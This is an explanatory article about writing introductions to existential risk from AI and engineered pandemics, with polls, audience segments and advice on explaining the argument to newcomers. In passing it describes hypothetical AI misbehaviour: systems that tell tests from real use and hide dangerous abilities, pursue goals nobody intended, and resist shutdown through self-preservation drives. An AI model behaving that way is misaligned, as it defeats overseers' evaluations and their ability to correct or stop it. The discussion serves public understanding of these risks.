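# Introductions to existential risk: writing for newcomers, busy readers and informed people who pass them on

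## What an introduction to existential risk is, and whom it is for

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An introduction, or explainer, is a short article, video or talk that presents such a risk to people who do not work on it. Two common topics are advanced artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, meaning outbreaks of a pathogen that someone has deliberately altered or built.

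### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), where he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can recover or find ways to cope. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside the category because humanity could eventually rebuild. This can sound callous, but Bostrom added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

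Extinction is the plainest example of an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) added civilisations that stagnate permanently, that reach technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or that reach it in good condition and then ruin their prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) has examples that would suit an explainer better: the survivors of a nuclear war live at subsistence level and never rebuild, or a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world. *What is existential security* gives an even shorter gloss: extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia.

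People who use the term treat these dangers as a separate class because the damage would be permanent. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived in the billion years or so that the Earth will stay habitable. Not everyone accepts this, and Greaves points out that the badness of extinction is less clear on views that judge outcomes by their effects on particular people, or that rank preventing suffering far above adding happiness. Writers of explainers can usually leave out this dispute, since a disaster that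 wiped out humanity would also kill everyone alive today.

Writers of introductions to existential risk have to choose between precision and plainness in almost every paragraph, including the one that defines the term. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by a writer for the group Convergence Analysis, offers a more exact definition that mentions humanity's descendants and "morally valuable outcomes", but doesn't recommend it because it is longer, perhaps weirder, and less likely to move anyone.

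### The two risks in brief

Bostrom's 2002 list of ways the world might end already included a badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered virus. He worried more about human inventions than about asteroids or volcanoes because humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no track record with technologies that do not exist yet.

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues that AI could be an existential risk in a long article, *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. Its core argument is that the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly any mental work a person can do, including designing better AI, and that if they succeed, change could come faster than governments and other institutions can adjust to it. Systems more capable than people might pursue goals that nobody intended, and people might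 be unable to stop them. Or a small group in control of such systems might use them to seize power and hold it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They wrote that by 2030 AI progress might slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically.

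The case for worrying about pandemics can start with history. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the people then alive, and the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million. A natural disease still probably won't finish off a species that has lasted some 200,000 years. An engineered one is more worrying, because a person could design a virus for maximum harm, which evolution does not select for. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the tools for altering organisms are getting cheaper and easier to use. Laboratories also have accidents (anthrax from a Soviet military site killed about 60 people in 1979), and both states and a religious sect have used disease as a weapon. AI may make this worse. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help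 novices make biological weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes a caveat from the same review, that it is much less certain how far this raises the danger in practice, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons. Whether any pandemic could kill everyone is also debated, since societies have recovered from outbreaks that killed half their members.

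Neither of those paragraphs contains a probability, and anyone writing an introduction has to decide whether to include one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. In a separate survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer for extinction or a comparable disaster was at least 5%. 80,000 Hours, which cites all these figures, thinks the tournament's estimates would probably be higher today, given what AI has done since. The tournament's median estimates for human extinction from biological causes ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. The biology specialists already worked on catastrophic risks and may be more worried than their colleagues, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades. A reader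 who sees only the top or bottom of such a range will get the wrong idea of how much the experts agree.

AI risk is also harder to introduce than pandemic risk, because everyone has lived through a pandemic. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* acknowledges near the start that the danger from AI is neither intuitive nor easy to visualise, and that many people begin as sceptics for that reason.

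### Four groups of viewers

A proper treatment of AI or pandemics takes much longer than a paragraph. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours released a recording of its current AI article that lasts an hour and 29 minutes. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* (Koehler and Hilton, 2025) takes an hour and three minutes. 80,000 Hours had been publishing articles of about this length for years when it tried something shorter.

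The result was a pair of videos of about ten minutes each, *Could AI wipe out humanity?* and *The next Black Death (or worse)*. The writer and director Phoebe Brooks adapted the scripts from articles on the website, and staff and outside experts helped to edit them. Bella (2024), in *Videos on the world's most pressing problems, by 80,000 Hours*, announced them on 21 March 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The announcement contains the clearest published statement of whom such a piece is for. It names four core audiences:

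- people who have never heard of these problems;
- people who have heard that the problems might be important but have not made time to read a long essay;
- people who know a lot about the problems but do not know 80,000 Hours;
- people who know a lot about the problems and would like a quick, digestible explainer, for example to send to someone newer.

This was the team's own judgement, and Bella cited no survey to support it. The same organisation had used a similar list for a podcast series. Its announcement, *Launching Effective Altruism*, recommends the series to complete beginners, to people who know the ideas but not the podcast, and to anyone with a friend who would find audio easier than long essays. So the groups are not specific to video, or to AI and pandemics. But both lists come from one publisher, and others divide the public differently. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Safety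 Public Materials*, a 2022 index of posts for outsiders, groups readers by role into machine-learning specialists, policymakers and the general public.

Bella gave two reasons for using video. Many people who would value the research probably found it hard to engage with as text, and a video could be more accessible and more fun. Video was also about 100 times cheaper to promote than articles for each additional hour of engagement. This advantage fell to about ten times after including the cost of making the videos, since the articles already existed.

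The announcement doesn't show how either number was calculated, so both are best read as one organisation's rough estimates. The smaller number also depends on audience size, because production is a fixed cost. A video that few people watch could easily cost more per hour than an old article, while one that keeps attracting viewers would move towards the 100-fold figure. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the writing, so a group with no article to adapt would have to pay for the research as well. The cost figures also don't measure learning, and an hour of watching may teach less than an hour of reading.

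One of the four groups, people who know the problems but have never come across 80,000 Hours, does not belong in a general account. They have nothing to learn from a ten-minute summary of the problems. Every organisation has such a group, and who is in it depends on how widely known that organisation is.

Viewers who already know a publisher may also trust it, but trust matters with any audience, so these viewers don't make a fourth one. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the announcement of a later YouTube channel, the team described the two videos as "initial experiments" and suspected that a direct video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on trust the viewer already had. They opened the new channel with a story instead.

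Introductions to existential risk are written for three kinds of reader. A newcomer has not met the argument before, but may be an expert in other things. A busy reader has heard that the subject may matter but will not read a long piece about it. An informed sharer knows the subject and wants a piece to send to others.

### What people know and how long they will stay

These three audiences differ both in what they know and in how much time they will give, so they don't form a single scale from ignorant to expert with busy readers in the middle. Newcomers know less than sharers. Busy readers stand out mainly for their lack of time, and many newcomers are short of it too.

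People can hear of a worry without knowing the argument for it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A writer in the United States should therefore no longer expect many adults to find the idea of dangerous AI new. But the poll question measured concern, and someone who is very concerned because of a headline or a film may still be a newcomer to the argument, unable to explain how the harm would come about. The team behind the later YouTube channel had roughly this audience in mind, people who were thoughtful, lightly followed the news about AI and weren't sure what to make of it.

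Four imagined people show how the two scales come apart.

| Person | Knowledge of the argument | Time they will give |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, a retired judge | None | A free afternoon |
| Ines, a hospital pharmacist | None | Ten minutes on a train |
| Tomas, who runs a bakery | Has heard that AI might threaten humanity, but not why | Ten minutes after closing |
| Daniel, a graduate student in biosecurity | Could teach it | As long as it takes |

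Ruth and Ines are both newcomers, but they need different introductions. Ruth is used to long documents and could manage the hour-and-a-half article if it explained its terms. Ines, despite her scientific training, would give up on it before her stop. Tomas, the busy reader, could watch the same ten-minute video as Ines. She might need an opening that says some people worry about AI, but he would be impatient with it.

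Daniel, the informed sharer, would happily read 50 pages, but he wants the introduction for his father, who knows nothing about engineered pandemics and will give the subject ten minutes because his son asked. The level and length should therefore suit the father's knowledge and patience rather than those listed in Daniel's own row. But Daniel reads the piece first, and he won't pass it on if he finds a mistake.

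## Deciding whom a piece is for

A good way to choose an audience is to start with the result. The writer decides what the piece should change, then works out who could bring that change about and what those people already know, before choosing a reader. Someone who starts with a script and looks for viewers afterwards can easily end up writing for their own friends.

### What the piece should change

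People publish introductions to existential risk to find recruits, to win votes, to influence policy, or simply so that more people understand the problem.

A piece meant to recruit people to the field needs to reach only a few, but they have to be willing to change careers. Technical training helps, though lawyers, organisers and writers can also contribute. Most recruits will need many hours of study before they can contribute much, so a video may succeed even if most viewers stop watching, as long as it leads a handful to a serious course.

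People who won't change careers can help in smaller ways, by voting, giving money, volunteering, writing to a politician or talking to friends. A video maker can therefore divide viewers into possible career-changers and the rest, and ask what a script offers each group. This division is crude because it puts a senator's chief of staff in the same group as a retired bus driver, even though the chief of staff could probably do much more about AI policy.

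The effect of a piece is roughly the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each person. Suppose a video gets a million views and one viewer in 200,000 changes career because of it, while a long article gets 5,000 readers and one in 1,000 does. Both lead five people to change career, so a writer can't tell from view counts alone which audience was the better choice.

A piece meant to win votes has to persuade many people, and the obstacle may be their priorities more than their beliefs. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of the sample.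 An explainer that persuades more people that extinction is possible would do little to change those priorities.

Policy can also change without a campaign, if a legislator's adviser understands a problem well enough to draft a sensible clause about it. The audience may then be a few dozen people, and a private briefing may suit them better than anything published.

General understanding is the hardest purpose to match to an audience, because no particular person has to act on it. One argument for pursuing it came up when Jain discussed the poll with colleagues, one of whom feared that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. In a crisis, public opinion could change very fast, and people who already understood the subject would be better able to judge politicians' proposals.

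### The public, policymakers and AI company staff

Effective altruists often compare problems by scale, neglectedness (how little attention a problem gets) and tractability (how easy it is to make progress). The same tests can compare audiences for a single problem. For AI risk they give roughly these results:

| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | High, but mostly through pressure on policymakers | High | Uncertain: easy to inform, harder to turn into results |
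| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, for people with access |
| Staff at leading AI companies | Very high per person | Low | Low, because commercial incentives outweigh information |

These ratings are judgements. A rigorous comparison would need at least a count of what the field spends on each audience, and nobody seems to have published one.

The public's rating for neglectedness looks doubtful in one respect, because many Americans already worry about AI and support regulating it. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A writer trying to persuade Americans to support safety standards would mostly be addressing people who already agree. But few seem to understand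 how a catastrophe could happen or feel that the matter is urgent.

The uncertain rating for tractability is easier to defend, because political scientists disagree about how much public opinion matters. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that economic elites dominate American policy. Paul Burstein's 2003 research review found that public opinion influences policy, and more so when the public cares about the issue. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, agree with Burstein. They argue that when an issue ranks low with the public, officials and organised interests largely settle it among themselves. They cite civil rights, climate change and gun rights as issues that campaigners pushed up the agenda. But they admit that public pressure over AI could lead only to shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

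The low rating for company staff is based on the idea that they have heard the arguments and that competition stops them from acting. A survey of AI researchers in general, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), gives this some support. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, and people who already want to slow down don't need an introduction to the reasons. But "staff at AI companies" includes both safety researchers who work on these arguments every day and engineers who may never have read one, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole group as well informed.

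These roles don't determine whether a reader is a newcomer, a busy reader or an informed sharer. A member of a legislature could be any of the three, and is quite likely to be both new to the subject and short of time. A writer who knows a reader's role knows what that person could do, but still has to find out what they know and how long they will keep reading.

### From narrow outreach to mass video

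Organisations that work on existential risk have changed their minds about how many people to address. Vaughan (2017) explained in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become sceptical of using the mass media.

Fidelity here means how much of an idea's detail survives as it passes from one person to another. It depends on how many ideas a channel can carry and in how much depth, whether the audience can ask questions, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. Long conversations do well on all four counts and political arguments on Twitter do badly.

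Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Supporters had written a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis about when it makes sense. Newspapers turned the idea into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

Besides accuracy, the Centre worried about how publicity would affect people's attitudes to an idea. Vaughan drew on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, in which people differ in how much they know about an idea and how favourably they feel towards it. Publicity that makes an idea better known without making it better liked may win some supporters quickly, but it can put off others who would have agreed after a more careful introduction. An idea could also be diluted as it spread, losing its distinctive parts until it hardly differed from what people already thought.

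By 2022 machine-learning researchers had become a separate audience. In March of that year Vael Gates interviewed roughly 100 AI experts about the risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Gates found these researchers preferred material aimed at them, usually technical writing by their peers with less philosophy in it. This was still narrow outreach, since it addressed one profession and tried to meet its standards.

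80,000 Hours then turned to video for large audiences. It tried two ten-minute videos in 2024, launched the AI in Context channel in 2025, and added accounts on Instagram and TikTok. In their introduction to the channel, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd wrote that after a decade of newsletters, articles and very long podcasts, "today's world calls for video". Their first long film retold *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends either in extinction or in an extreme concentration of power.

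The case for broad outreach depends partly on politics. If governments act only on issues that many voters care about, a few thousand well-informed readers won't be enough. Trippenbach and colleagues add that if the public stays quiet, the industry will probably be lightly regulated, because technology companies lobby so well. Broad outreach can also reach useful people whom nobody would have thought to invite to a conference.

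The case for narrow outreach is still strong where a misunderstanding would do serious harm. Someone who wrongly believes that AI safety is about robots with guns may be a little harder to teach later, but an official who misunderstands what a safety test can detect may write the mistake into law. Some details in writing about pandemics could also help someone who wants to cause harm.

But Vaughan's argument works best when the people who hold an idea can decide when the public will hear of it. In 2017 they largely could, at least for an idea like earning to give, but they can't for AI risk now that most Americans say they are worried about it. If a writer decides not to address the public, people will still hear about AI risk from headlines, films and other people's clips, so silence no longer protects the idea from distortion.

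Awareness has also spread unevenly. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. There is no evidence that explainers caused this gap, and the behaviour of politicians and companies seems at least as likely a cause. Still, the gap matters to anyone who wants a law that both parties will support, because almost all the new concern is among liberals.

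### What the public has heard

Polls are the easiest evidence to get of what an audience knows, but they mostly measure how much people have heard about a subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. About 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, 19% had heard a little, and 5% had heard nothing.

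Awareness varied widely between groups. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 47% had heard little or nothing about it, compared with 9% of heavy users. The figure was 11% for adults under 30 and 31% for those aged 65 or over. A writer posting on a technology site therefore has a very different audience from one speaking at a retirement community, even if both think they are addressing "the public".

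People are also inconsistent in reporting what they have heard. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked nearly all of the same people the same question four months apart, and their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average hardly moved, so much of the change was probably noise, though some people had presumably learned more in between.

Another survey, the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), found that adults felt no better informed about AI than a year earlier, despite all the news about it in that time. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount went from 47% to 45%, and the share who said they knew hardly anything went from 17% to 19%.

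All these questions are about AI in general. On existential risk, pollsters have asked mainly about worry, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Jain's 27% thought extinction likely. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology of any kind will cause the end of the human race. If people answered consistently, at least as many should be concerned about technology of any kind as about AI alone. The polls were separate, and recent news may have raised the Quinnipiac figure, but the difference between "could potentially threaten" and "will cause" probably explains a lot of the gap.

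The same caution applies to what people think the danger is. People can hold two fears at once, and a question that makes them pick one will hide the other. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll from the same month, reports that most Americans do worry about AI acting on its own.

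Concern about AI also varies by political party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

None of these polls asked people to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the writer of an introduction most needs to know how they would answer.

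### Groups that share an outlook

A national average describes few individual readers well. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about AI's effects, 60% worried about what it would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others.

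The foundation then looked for audience segments, groups of people whose answers showed a similar outlook. Each respondent had placed themselves on fifteen sliders, each between two opposing statements. Answers to related questions tend to be correlated, so treating five questions about civic life as five separate opinions would give them too much weight. To avoid this, the analysts first used principal component analysis to combine the sliders into a set of uncorrelated scores. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.

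Next they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as several overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre, size and shape. For every respondent the model gives a probability of belonging to each cloud, and the analysts put people in whichever was most probable. To decide how many clouds to use, they relied on the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

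L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better. Extra clouds improve the fit but also raise k. With about 10,000 respondents, each additional quantity has to raise log L by about 4.6 to be worth including. The analysts settled on twenty segments.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* singles out five groups because their members worried more about some aspect of AI, or felt their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action. The five are Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of them.

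Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI. Many have mid-level office jobs, and they are twice as likely as average to think that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. World Guardians (earlier called Globalist Guardians), an estimated 31.2 million people, are somewhat older and better off. They get their news from national and local television, and worry less about their own jobs than about society and future generations. About 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, more than in any other segment.

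This is useful to someone who wants the public to put pressure on politicians, because it suggests who might respond and where to find them. For example, a TikTok video is probably a poor way to reach people who watch the local news. The segments are less useful for other purposes. The sliders recorded attitudes, so a segment can include both people who know the argument about existential risk and people who have never heard it. The foundation also chose the groups partly for their high level of civic activity, so that activity is not a finding.

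The boundaries between segments are also less firm than they look. The analysis split about 10,000 people into twenty segments, an average of 500 each, or 100 per country. Each respondent was placed in only one segment, even if the model rated another nearly as likely. Poland was given the same weight as the United States. In a Swedish follow-up, Futurion (2026) found people more negative about AI's effects than in the original five countries, especially on disinformation and unemployment. A writer outside those five countries would do better to ask local people than to rely on these segments.

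### What people see on YouTube and TikTok

Surveys record what people tell pollsters, and social media gives some idea of what they had seen beforehand. *Memes > Doom* (2026) examined about 25,000 videos about AI posted that year on YouTube and TikTok, with more than two billion views in total. Its analysts transcribed the videos, used language models to sort them by attitude and topic, and checked samples by hand to set the thresholds for sorting.

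Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that opposed it by about three to one. Memes and visual effects, such as dancing pandas, drew 43% of the views of favourable videos, and videos about getting a job or working faster drew another 25%. Among the videos that opposed AI, the largest topic was the theft of artists' work, with 22% of views. Deepfakes and misinformation had 19%, job losses 13% and existential risk 8%.

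That 8% is a share of the opposing videos only. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of the whole collection. Many of the most popular examples were clips of well-known figures, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, giving a warning, or summaries of what such people think. Someone who had seen only these would know that a famous scientist is frightened but might not know why. Tomas the baker could easily have got his vague idea of the danger this way.

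The figures are a better guide to what people come across than to what they believe. The analysts classified what the creators expressed, and one reader of the analysis objected that a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints would still count as favourable. Another reader doubted that a silly AI-generated clip shows approval of AI at all. Calm explainers that took no side may also be missing from the collection, because the analysts searched for words that suggested a positive or negative attitude.

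An introduction to existential risk will therefore usually appear among jokes, job tips and complaints about stolen drawings. Viewers may already know that AI can make panda videos but still need an explanation of why anyone would call it dangerous.

### Why expertise is a poor guide

Even experts may need an introduction. To test this, Field asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academic researchers, to rate their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

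One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. It is one of the main ideas in the usual argument that AI could be an existential risk. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the idea, which understates their familiarity with it. Scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that have become more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58%. Even the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests, was unfamiliar to a third.

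By comparison, 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Safety researchers knew the safety ideas better than their colleagues did, but were slightly less familiar with the ordinary machine-learning ideas.

Field found that people who knew less about safety ideas tended to worry less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Ignorance may make people complacent, in which case a good introduction would correct that, or people who were already worried may have read more about the subject. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of them is about four people.

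A vocabulary test can also underestimate what someone understands. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some of them evidently understood much of the idea without knowing its name. These readers might be better prepared for a piece that avoids the jargon than the survey suggests.

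Field also gave each expert one of four passages at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

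Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Commenting on the passages, one reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to arguments that extrapolate trends.

Field suggests that experts have settled views of AI, either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may not be able to control, and that a short passage won't change those views. That may well be right, but this experiment is too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable. A five-minute excerpt is also a weak test of what a complete, well-made explainer could do.

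Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in safety were probably more likely to answer. If so, AI experts in general know even less about these ideas than the respondents did. Having worked in the wider technology industry doesn't seem to affect people's fears much. In YouGov's survey, 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

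A machine-learning professor may need the same argument as Ines the pharmacist, told differently. Both need an explanation of why a capable system could be dangerous, but the professor doesn't need to be told how a model learns, and will want evidence where Ines might accept an analogy.

### A worked choice for one video

AISafety.info, a small team that explains AI risk to the general public, planned an overview video of about 12 minutes with the presenter Rob Miles for two audiences. The first was people who cared about other problems and found most material on AI safety too technical. The second was people who accepted the argument but found it tiring to explain to friends. Before filming, the team asked the first group to read the script and say whether it worked for them. It invited the second group to check the facts and send the script to unconvinced friends and relatives.

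Suppose Marta runs a three-person charity in Ohio that can afford only one video about AI risk. One colleague wants to attract future researchers, and the other wants to reach as many people as possible. A committee of the state legislature is due to consider a bill in the spring that would require independent safety tests for advanced AI systems, and Marta decides she wants the committee to pass it.

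The committee's members can bring that about. If Marta knew one of their advisers, she would drop the video and write a two-page briefing. She doesn't, so she needs residents who will contact their representatives. That rules out most of the people her second colleague hopes to reach, as well as the future researchers, who may be excellent recruits but mostly won't be able to affect a vote in the spring. She settles on members of union branches, parent-teacher groups and churches in the committee members' districts, because they already go to meetings.

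The national polls suggest that these people are uneasy about AI and would support safety standards, but Marta doesn't know whether they could explain the danger. She asks a dozen of them to describe in their own words how AI might threaten humanity. Ten have heard that it could, but only two can describe how, and one of those two bases the answer on a film. When she asks how long they would watch a video about it, most say ten minutes.

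Marta has found that her viewers are mostly busy readers. Her draft opened with three minutes on what AI is and closed with three on why companies should face independent tests. She cuts most of both, because her viewers already use AI and agree about the tests. She spends the time on what they couldn't explain: how a system could come to pursue something nobody intended, why its makers might not notice, and what an outside tester could look for. She accepts that the two people who had never heard of the danger will find the opening abrupt, and links to a slower introduction under the video.

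## Writing for people new to the subject

The slower introduction that Marta linked to under her video is for people who have never heard the argument. They don't know the vocabulary or the steps that lead from a chatbot to a catastrophe, and they have no particular reason to believe the person explaining it. Writers usually catch unfamiliar words, but a missing step is harder to catch because someone who knows the argument fills it in without noticing.

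### Inferential distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity, described this problem in October 2007 in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. *Inferential Distance*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, defines the term as the number of steps or concepts that one person has to share before another can understand the point.

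In Yudkowsky's example, a hunter-gatherer who discovers an oasis only has to tell the others where it is, because everyone already knows what water is for. A biologist defending evolution has a harder job. A physicist will be impressed to hear that evolution is the simplest explanation, because physicists learn how well simple theories have done in the history of science. Someone without that training will find the remark mildly interesting and wonder why the biologist makes so much of it. Yudkowsky thought that explainers in this position usually take their explanation back one step when they need to go back two or more.

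His explanation was that our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their background knowledge, so nobody had to explain more than one new idea at a time. He offered no experimental evidence for this, but the practical advice doesn't depend on the explanation. An argument should start from something the audience already accepts, and each later claim should rest on the earlier ones. Listeners tend to decide that a speaker who makes an unsupported claim is crazy, especially when the conclusion is that AI may kill everyone.

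A safety researcher can infer directly from instrumental convergence that an advanced AI system might resist shutdown. Ines, the pharmacist, first needs to hear that AI systems can pursue aims, that training produces these aims, that nearly any aim is easier to achieve while the system is running, and that a capable enough system could act on that fact. If she hears only the conclusion, she will probably picture a robot from a film.

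### The curse of knowledge

People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford University, asked volunteers to tap out well-known songs while other people tried to name them. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, but the listeners heard only the taps. The tappers predicted that the listeners would get half of the songs right, but they got three out of 120, or 2.5%.

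Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, studied how the problem develops as people learn. In each of three rounds, 131 students answered the same 40 trivia questions, were told the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each answer without studying it. By the third round the students had learned many of the answers, and their estimates were on average further from the true figures, which came from a separate group of 100 students. They had also become worse at telling which questions other people would find hard.

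That second failing matters more to a writer, who has limited space and must decide which steps to explain. Both effects were small, and trivia is much simpler than an argument about AI. But Tullis and Feder cite earlier experiments in which the bias persisted after researchers warned people about it or told them to consider the other person's perspective. Their own results suggest that it persists because people lose their best clue to how hard a question is once they know the answer, and trying harder doesn't bring the clue back. A writer therefore can't fix the problem by rereading the draft and imagining a beginner, and should ask some real beginners, as Marta did.

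### Whom newcomers will believe

Newcomers can't check most of what they hear about AI, so they have to decide whether to trust the speaker. Some obvious authorities are widely distrusted. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in which 59% distrusted AI companies and 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI.

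Mike's *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research* begins its case with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI threatens humanity at 10–25%. Many readers will suspect a sales pitch, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Mike anticipates this and turns to people who gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up about $2 million when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google partly for the same reason. Suspicious readers have more reason to trust them. But giving up money only shows that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong, so the piece still needs to argue for the risk itself.

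Yudkowsky warns against treating an argument as decisive when the audience has heard only enough to find it interesting. He also warns against hinting that the audience is a dozen steps behind, because people find that condescending.

### The steps of the argument

An introduction to AI risk has to cover six topics, and their order matters because each leaves readers with a question that the next answers. Surveys have measured only a few of newcomers' misunderstandings, so a writer has to guess at the rest.

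A good introduction for newcomers starts with what AI systems can do now. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. The other half know AI mostly by hearsay. People in both groups may think of AI as a program that answers questions, which makes it hard to see how it could end the world. An introduction could instead say, "AI systems can now do long pieces of work on a computer, such as writing and testing a program, with little help from a person."

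The reader then needs to know how companies make these systems. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question, 45% thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Anyone who believes either of these will reasonably assume that an engineer could find the dangerous line and delete it, and the rest of the argument will make no sense to them. A writer could say, "To make an AI system, engineers set up a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and a computer keeps adjusting them until the program gives the kind of answers its makers want. The engineers don't write the rules that the program follows."

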